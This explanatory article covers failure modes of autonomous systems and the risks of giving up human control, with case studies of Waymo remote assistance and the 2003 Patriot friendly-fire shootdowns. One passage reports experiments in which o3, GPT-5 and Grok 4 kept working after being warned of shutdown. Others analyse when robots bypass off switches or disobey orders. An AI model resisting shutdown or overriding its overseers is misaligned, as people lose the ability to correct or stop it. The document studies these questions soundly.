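# Failure modes of autonomous systems and the risks of giving up human control

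## What it means to hand control to a machine

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions for a stretch of time without a person approving each one. Even a household thermostat qualifies, since it reads the temperature and switches the heating on and off all night. Other examples are an airliner's autopilot, a driverless taxi, and an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, browse the web and change files over many steps.

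Delegation means giving a machine the authority to decide something a person used to decide. Scharre (2016) describes it as the essence of autonomy in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. People delegate because machines can be faster, cheaper or more accurate, and there is a formal argument that delegation improves outcomes if certain assumptions hold. To judge that argument, or any accident, one has to know exactly which decisions the person handed to the machine, and phrases like "self-driving car" tend to obscure this.

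Some writers use "autonomous" only for more sophisticated machines. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence weapons, Bode and Watts (2021) call a function automated if it follows a fixed sequence and autonomous if sensor readings determine its next action. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous by that test, though not very smart. They admit that the distinction is hard to draw in practice. They also find that both kinds of function cause similar trouble for the people who work with them, because both make the system more complex, so the broader definition loses little by covering both.

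### Which functions, and how much

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard that gives the car industry most of its vocabulary for automated driving. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving into strategic effort (whether, when and where to go), tactical effort (when to overtake, how fast to travel) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). In a driverless taxi, the passenger still chooses the destination, and the machine does the tactical and operational work.

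People keep a role even when cars drive themselves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company's cars send questions to remote workers when the software needs help with a scene. The workers do not steer or watch any car continuously, and the software can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Tesla, by contrast, told a US senator that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the driving the cars do on their own.

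Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a widely used model of automation, list four classes of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan does much of the analysis but leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor. Calling the whole arrangement "autonomous" or "not autonomous" would hide this division of work.

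How much a machine can do alone differs from how much people let it do alone. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a fair amount unaided, but a large team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have cost so much. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its competence justifies. Competence depends on the setting. A thermostat that works well in a house, for example, would be useless outdoors in Antarctica.

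Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Bradshaw and colleagues distrust such scales because a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labour between person and machine. SAE International applies its levels to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can offer cruise control at Level 1 and automated valet parking at Level 4. That seems a sensible compromise, since a level is informative as long as it is clear which function or feature it describes.

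### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role come from engineering diagrams of control loops. A person is in the loop if the machine waits for approval before each action, on the loop if the machine carries on unless the person intervenes, and out of the loop if no one can intervene in time. Scharre uses a thermostat to show that these roles depend little on the machine itself. A family away from home is out of the loop, but if the same thermostat is connected to a phone, whoever is looking at the phone is on the loop.

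The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful but often mislead people, partly because specialists define them differently. If a weapon picks its own target and then waits for human approval, Scharre counts the person as in the loop. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, put that person on the loop, because the operator only reacts to a choice the program has already made. They add that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, the required approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit.

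A system's automation level also describes what its designer intended the person to do, which may differ from what the person is doing. Under SAE International's Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. If that human falls asleep, the standard still classes them as the "fallback-ready user".

A person overseeing an autonomous system can be awake and present and still make a mistake. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026),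 a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident but gives no cause for the worker's mistake.

The labels leave out effective control, which is the information, time, skill and means a person needs to change what the machine does. A person can lack any one of these while having the others.

- **Information.** In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally and the pilots had the controls in their hands, but they kept misreading what it was doing until it stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. Scharre puts part of the blame on poor displays and on automation whose workings the crew could not see.
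- **Time.** A steering wheel gives a passenger little real control over a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, especially a passenger who was looking elsewhere. Scharre calls this "the illusion of control".
- **Skill.** Automated cars can travel in a fast convoy with very small gaps between them. SAE International notes that such a car may delay handing over to its driver until it has left the convoy, because people may not be able to drive safely that close together.
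- **Means.** A stop button may be broken. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, class it as a "pseudo-option", along with workplaces where nobody takes account of what the overseer does.

Other lists differ a little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes authority, the right to intervene, which falls under means here. Sterz and colleagues also require the overseer to have self-control and a genuine wish to prevent the harm. Their example of lost self-control is an overseer whose job, watching a fleet of automated vehicles, is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Under the four conditions, this person mostly lacks time, because they notice the problem too late to act.

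People can be blamed for harm even when they lack effective control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes humans responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

People can keep control of a machine without watching its every action. Someone who can predict what it will do, and who uses it only where that behaviour is acceptable, already has a good deal of control before switching it on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar case for limited permissions and automatic checks, with human attention saved for the decisions that matter most. How far this can go is disputed. Bode and Watts accept that it helps when designers limit a weapon's targets and commanders limit where and how long it operates. But they deny that such limits can make up for an operator who cannot understand or question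 the machine's choice at the moment of firing.

### What counts as a failure

An autonomous system fails when it does something other than what people wanted. The Austin taxi failed even though it hit nothing. Scharre defines failure more narrowly, as a departure from what the human operator intended. That definition works for a weapon but less well for a car on a public street, where the children boarding the bus also have a stake in what the car does. Scharre also equates failure with a loss of effective control, but it is better to separate the two, because a driver who sees the car drift and brakes in time still has effective control of a failing machine.

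According to Scharre, the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task and surroundings are, and on how long it runs before someone corrects it. For example, a fault that is a nuisance when a car is on a closed track may be lethal on a crowded street.

The simplest failures are broken parts, such as the frozen sensors on Flight 447, and faulty code. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 where testing is rigorous. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors.

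A machine can also misread its inputs when every part works as designed. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, image-recognition networks were given patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines, and labelled them as animals or everyday objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The same networks were about as good as people at recognising ordinary pictures. Scharre was worried by how alien the errors were, because operators can't plan for mistakes they can't imagine. People misread situations too, as the remote worker in Michigan did.

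In a case of misspecification, the system does what it was built or told to do, but that is not what people wanted. For example, if someone sets an alarm clock for seven in the evening instead of seven in the morning, the clock works correctly but its owner is late for work. Repairing the clock or making it more reliable would not help, because the error is in the setting.

The last kind of failure is a harmful interaction between parts that each work. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. No component had worn out, and everybody knew about the date line, but the tests had never checked how the software handled crossing it. One could also call this a bug, and a full classification would have to deal with many cases that fit two categories. But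 interactions pose a separate engineering problem. As a system grows, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, and a report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which Scharre quotes, concluded that there are too many to test them all.

### Three meanings of "giving up control"

Handing control to a machine can mean that people no longer approve each of its actions. This mildest sense applies to every autonomous system by definition. A passenger in a self-driving taxi, for example, does not confirm each lane change. People who give up control in this way may still be able to stop the machine at any moment, and may effectively control everything they care about.

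It can also mean that people cannot stop the machine. Stopping it safely depends partly on a working brake or switch, and partly on having a safe state, which is a condition that the system can enter when it cannot go on and that does no further harm. For road vehicles, this is called a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot continue. Typically the car pulls onto the shoulder, turns on its hazard lights, cuts its motor and calls for help. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often do this if they lose contact with remote staff. Some risk remains, since a car that has to stop in a live lane is still in the way. An airliner at cruising altitude has no comparable state, because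 somebody else must fly it if the autopilot is switched off.

The third meaning of handing over control is that people cannot take the role back later. Some driverless taxis have no controls for a human driver, so a passenger can stop the car with an emergency lever but cannot drive it. In the convoy, the obstacle to taking back control lasts only until the car has moved clear of the others. Elsewhere, it can become lasting over the years as experienced people leave and their successors never learn to do the job by hand.

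Bode and Watts describe a slow change of this sort in air defence, based on a catalogue of 28 weapon systems and a close study of several mistaken shootdowns. As machines took over one task after another, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and human control has "come to mean less over time". In their reading, militaries got used to this small human role without any government openly debating whether it was acceptable. Bode and Watts favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, and their claim about unspoken norms is hard to prove from open sources, but the sequence they describe is plausible. It matters because the three kinds of loss are not equally easy to undo. Restoring approval for each act may only require changing a setting, whereas taking back a role requires trained people, equipment they can operate, and an organisation that still has a place for them.

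## The argument that giving up control improves outcomes

Suppose a machine has exactly your aims and judges every situation at least as well as you do. Letting it decide then cannot make you worse off on average over all the ways things might turn out. If it would choose the same act as you, nothing changes, and if it would choose differently, you can expect its choice to serve your aims at least as well as yours would. Its decision may still turn out badly, but you had no reason to expect a better result from deciding yourself.

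Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, illustrate this with a bet. The world is in one of two states, which a person thinks are equally likely. Betting on the right state wins 1 and betting on the wrong one loses 1, so the person's expected gain is zero. A better-informed agent gives the first state a probability of 80% when it is true, and the second 90% when it is true. The agent is never certain, but it always gives the true state the higher probability, so anyone who lets it place the bet wins 1 in either state.

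The premise is more demanding than it sounds. To hand over every possible decision, a person needs "total trust" in the agent. This means that for every quantity and every number t, if the person learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, the person must expect that too. If the two have different aims, the person must also come to agree almost perfectly with the agent's preferences on learning what drives its choices. Handing over a narrow task requires far less. People give their savings to a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay, and this is sensible if the adviser's skill is worth more than the fees. The argument is therefore much stronger for handing over a particular job than for handing over everything.

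### Managers, soldiers and drivers

Economists have studied the same choice inside firms. An employee often knows more about a job than the manager does, but may want something different. The manager can let the employee decide, or can ask for a report, which the employee may slant, and then decide. Dessein (2002) proved in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that letting the employee decide is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that the employee's bias distorts the report much more than it would distort the decision. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the manager worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which suggests that requiring human approval can make outcomes worse.

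A manager can also let an employee choose only from a permitted set of options, as with a spending cap. The economist Bengt Holmström was the first to model this arrangement. In a laboratory game that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof designed, a worker privately learns which of four situations holds, and somebody must pick one of three projects. In three of the situations, the manager and the worker prefer the same project. In the fourth, the manager would earn 120 from her own favourite and only 10 from the worker's. If she delegates, she should give the worker a free choice as long as the fourth situation comes up less than 30% of the time. Between 30% and about 48%, she should forbid the project the worker prefers in that situation, even though it is sometimes the best one for both of them. Above that, she should allow no choice.

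The people playing managers tightened the limits as conflict became more likely, but they often kept the decision for themselves and relied on what the worker told them. This was not obviously a mistake, because workers mostly lied only when the two sides' interests actually conflicted.

Parts of this theory don't apply well to machines. In Dessein's model, the manager knows how far the employee's aims differ from her own, and Herrmann and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, observes that theories of delegation assume an organisation can revise the limits it sets. A firm can cancel an employee's signing authority overnight, but people can't always take back a role from a machine as quickly.

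*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. Anger and fear don't cloud its judgment. It may have better sensors and combine more sources of information than a person could in the time available. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

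Most of Arkin's evidence is about people. In a 2006 survey from the US Surgeon General's Office, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. These figures leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show that a machine would do better. Arkin concedes that robots will not be perfect, and lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. In a later statement, Arkin recommended autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or high-intensity war between states.

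Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, worries that the reliability of a robot's programming could make the robot fragile in conditions its programmers did not foresee. But armies have little reason to field weapons they cannot predict. Horowitz treats this as an empirical question, but evidence was hard to gather in 2016 because most of the weapons did not exist.

The argument for driverless cars rests on the same kind of comparison. A computer does not drink, text or fall asleep, and it can watch every direction at once. If it crashes less often per mile than human drivers, putting it in charge saves lives, even though it will still kill some people whom a human driver would have spared. In this case there is a record to examine, including Waymo's. But the average for human drivers includes the drunk and the exhausted, so a car could beat that average and still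 drive worse than a careful, sober person, for whom the premise "judges better than you" would be false.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies in reverse, to when a machine should leave a decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with one robot, one human and one proposed act. The act is worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot's goal is to maximize the value to the human, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

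The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the act and waiting, which gives the human a chance to press the off switch. A rational human lets the act go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

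Deferring to the human is never worse on average than acting directly, which is worth E[U], or not acting, which is worth 0. The human allows the act only when U is positive, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0, which averages at least E[U] and at least 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. For example, if the act has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of doing 20 worth of harm, acting directly is worth 1 on average, not acting is worth 0, and deferring is worth 7.

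| Robot's choice | U = 10 (70%) | U = −20 (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting helps only because of what the human knows. If lightning rather than a person might trip the switch, waiting would have no advantage, because lightning would stop good and bad acts alike.

A human who sometimes errs is somewhere between the two. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 13p, which beats acting at once as long as p is below about 46%. If the robot is instead 95% confident that the act is worth 10, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5p, so the robot should defer only to someone who errs less than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving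 car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

They also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the act rises with the act's true value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

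If the robot is wrongly certain, the variance of its belief about U is zero, so the first term of the formula vanishes and only the loss from being overruled remains. A robot that is sure U is 10 values acting at 10 and deferring at 10 at most, so any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes it act. If the act really does 20 worth of harm, the robot has overridden a person who was right, and nothing in its calculation distinguishes that person from the toddler.

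Designers cannot fix this by making robots as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. Thorstad (2026) likewise finds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that later proposals for making AI systems accept shutdown reduce their performance.

The game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on version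 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, with a payoff of -1, while code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, with a payoff of -5.

If the assistant always asks, the user's best strategy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average gain of 1. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average gain rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly aligned machine with a perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass the off switch. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information makes the best policy defer less.

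All these results assume a machine that is already trying to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building one a difficult open problem. Only experiments can show how real systems respond to shutdown. Thorstad discusses one in which three leading models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) continued a task in 88% to 95% of runs after being warned of an imminent shutdown. An instruction to comply nearly eliminated this behavior in o3 and GPT-5 but not in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated it in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down. Thorstad reasonably concludes that a single study of a harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes. Still, these experiments suggest that deference can depend on how clearly people phrase a request, a factor the mathematics does not include.

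### Disobedience and wrong models

A machine that always obeys people will repeat their errors. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an obedient robot with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever best fits its estimate. They prove that if the second robot's model is correct, it does at least as well as the obedient one in every round, and better overall unless the human is perfectly rational. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying. The worse the human's judgment, the more the second robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

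The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that determine their value, a robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had unnecessary features still did better than the obedient one. Omissions are worse because they can make a sensible order look like a mistake. If a car's model of its owner covers speed and comfort but not ice, for example, the car has no good explanation for her order to slow down on a frozen road.

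Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) while it compares each order with the action it would have chosen using its model. If the two differ too often, the robot keeps obeying after that period. This helped in the simulations. Overall, they advise that robots should one day decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

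*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can defeat such schemes. In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with them. In Carey's example, a risky act is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50, depending on what the human wants, and a safe act gains 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus belongs. With that error, the robot values the risky act at 2 or 54, so it prefers that act whatever the human wants. It will ignore an order to shut down, because the order gives it no information that would change the ranking. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human should expect a net loss from using the robot.

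The off-switch theorem is still true, but it assumes the robot's beliefs about the human are correct, and here they are not. The check that Milli and colleagues propose can fail in the same way. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. While it watches the human choose the good one, its predictions look perfect.

Hard-wiring the shutdown command fixes the problem in Carey's example, and the human can then expect to gain 0.9. But the fix fails if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the command works. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the program is wrong. Engineers would consider it ordinary prudence to keep a safety mechanism independent of the parts most likely to fail.

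### A better average can hide a worse bet

Suppose people err once in 100 decisions, a machine errs once in 1,000, and every error does the same harm. Over 100,000 decisions, people would make about 1,000 errors and the machine about 100, so delegating to the machine would avoid the harm of about 900 errors.

Now add a shared fault, a defect present in every copy of the machine. It starts on average once in 100,000 decisions and spoils every decision from then until somebody notices and stops it. If that takes 100 decisions, delegation is still an excellent deal. If it takes 2,000, delegation is worse than leaving people in charge. The break-even point is where the fault uses up the whole saving:

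(0.01 − 0.001) ÷ 0.00001 = 900 decisions

(The exact figure is 909, because people would have made a few errors during the fault as well.)

A machine that makes one decision a minute takes 15 hours to make 900 decisions, which is plenty of time for somebody to notice a problem. A thousand copies that each make one decision a second make 900 decisions in 0.9 seconds.

Making the machine more accurate in ordinary use hardly helps. Eliminating its everyday errors would raise the limit only from 900 decisions to 1,000, while halving the frequency of the shared fault would double the limit. Yet tests measure everyday accuracy best. The fault has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 decisions, so in most trials the machine would appear ten times better than people and the fault would go undetected.

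People can share faults too, for instance if they all learned from the same bad manual. But they differ more than copies of a program do, and they usually work more slowly.

### The five assumptions

The case for delegation depends on five assumptions. The first two would be enough if they held for every decision, but people only have evidence that they hold on average. The other three determine how much harm the exceptions cause.

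1. The machine has the right aim. It pursues what people want, and not merely what they wrote down or what its training happened to reward.
2. It reads the world soundly. Its sensors, data and model of the situation are good enough in the conditions where people actually use it, including the rare ones.
3. Its errors do not repeat across copies. A mistake in one place makes the same mistake elsewhere no more likely.
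4. There is time to intervene. Someone, or some independent safeguard, can notice a fault and stop it before the losses exceed what delegation has saved.
5. The harm can be undone. The worked example lets a thousand good decisions pay for a few bad ones, but good decisions cannot pay for a loss that leaves nobody in a position to make any more.

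## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003: supervisors who trusted the machine

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews stopped Iraqi ballistic missiles that people could hardly have intercepted without automation. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times, people were supervising the machine and could in principle have prevented the launch. The shootdowns therefore bear on two of the assumptions behind delegating decisions to machines: that the machine interprets its surroundings correctly, and that someone has time to intervene.

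### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. The radar follows objects in the sky, and a computer sorts each one, called a track, into a category such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on a radar's signal). According to Bode and Watts, the computer bases this on the object's flight profile, where it came from and whether it follows the rules for friendly air traffic. The battery also has a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which can send out a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

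The people in the van see aircraft only as icons on a screen, which MIT Technology Review describes as the computers' conclusions.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence the process.

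When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each step. Officials said Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel. A congressional report cited by Bode and Watts put the share below 9%. The army's confidence in automatic mode may therefore have rested on interceptions that mostly did not happen.

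### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident that followed.

1. The Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet. Its flight path now matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered missiles available all over the world.
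2. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer.
4. The crew fired in self-defence. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The IFF check failed both in the aircraft and at the Patriot battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the airmen saw no warning light. The ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could send encrypted signals, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although an IFF unit without power might not have answered in that mode either.

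The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This limited connection may explain why the codes were missing. It also denied the crew a wider picture of the air traffic around them, which might have shown that the track was friendly. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

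The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. Perhaps the two count from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may not survive. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

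### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. But this meant that switching a launcher from standby to "ready" now amounted to permission to shoot.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were near Karbala, heading back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. A Patriot battery reported one of the jets to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered two missiles to be launched,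 which shot down the jet and killed its pilot.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step. The tactical director at the command centre meant only to prepare when ordering, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or had forgotten it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the director triggered the launch unintentionally, and the safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident helped to cause the second.

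Hawley also says that there was no missile, only a false track caused by radar interference, and that the jet happened to be in the interceptor's path when its seeker switched on. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how such "ghost tracks" could arise when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft. In that case, the agreement between the two batteries would be almost worthless as evidence. A second report is reassuring if the two observers make mistakes independently, but here the second radar may have helped to create the mistake.

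The air force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, the crews had no more ballistic missiles to stop.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

US Patriot crews made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Ding puts the friendly-fire share at 25%, or three out of 12, by including an incident on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, hurting nobody. That was also friendly fire, but the Patriot did not shoot, so 18% is the better measure of its mistakes.

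The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions clearly worked and the ninth probably did. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two shootdowns in that many flights is roughly one in 20,000, so Patriot handled friendly aircraft correctly more than 99.99% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since some flights passed many batteries and others none. For a crew about to fire, the share of targets that turn out to be friendly matters more, and it was nearly one in five. That share was high despite the low error rate because almost everything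 in the sky was friendly. If the error rate had been one in 4,500 flights, half of the engagements would have been mistakes.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but conditions in Iraq in 2003 were nearly the opposite. The board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, warships and radar aircraft shared too little information. It recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they knew when to overrule the computer.

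### Crews who learned to trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory took up the question and spent months reading the inquiry files and interviewing people who knew the system.

They traced the problem to decades before the war, when designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but this was not included in operator training. After 1991, the army gave crews less training and put less experienced people in the van. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Crews mastered routines that the army's own board of inquiry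 dismissed as "rote drills". The board called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

Hawley attributes the crews' decisions to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. This doesn't perfectly fit the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had little other evidence. They had no IFF reply and no wider air picture, and the one symbol on their screen indicated that they were about to be hit. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but would have risked being hit. The diagnosis fits the army as an institution much better, because it had test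 results showing that the computer made this kind of mistake and had years to act on them.

Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode and been ignored, so he is not a neutral witness. But he set out his concerns in a 1992 paper, so they were not hindsight. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

Hawley proposes training crews for longer on difficult and ambiguous cases, so that they learn when the computer is likely to be wrong. He is not very optimistic about this, because people are poor at watching for rare faults, and he writes that he is no longer sure what an "adequately trained" supervisor would be. After the war, the army started teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. In a later test of updated software, friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", and in 2017 Hawley reported that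 similar errors still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script.

### A fault in how the army buys software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the decisive mistakes came earlier, when the army and its contractors developed the software. They used a waterfall process, in which the buyer sets the requirements at the start and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. The soldiers who will operate it can comment mainly at the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves some dangers undiscovered and makes others too expensive to fix once found.

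A gap between programmers and users had already caused problems with Patriot. In February 1991, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed nobody would run the computer for that long without restarting it.

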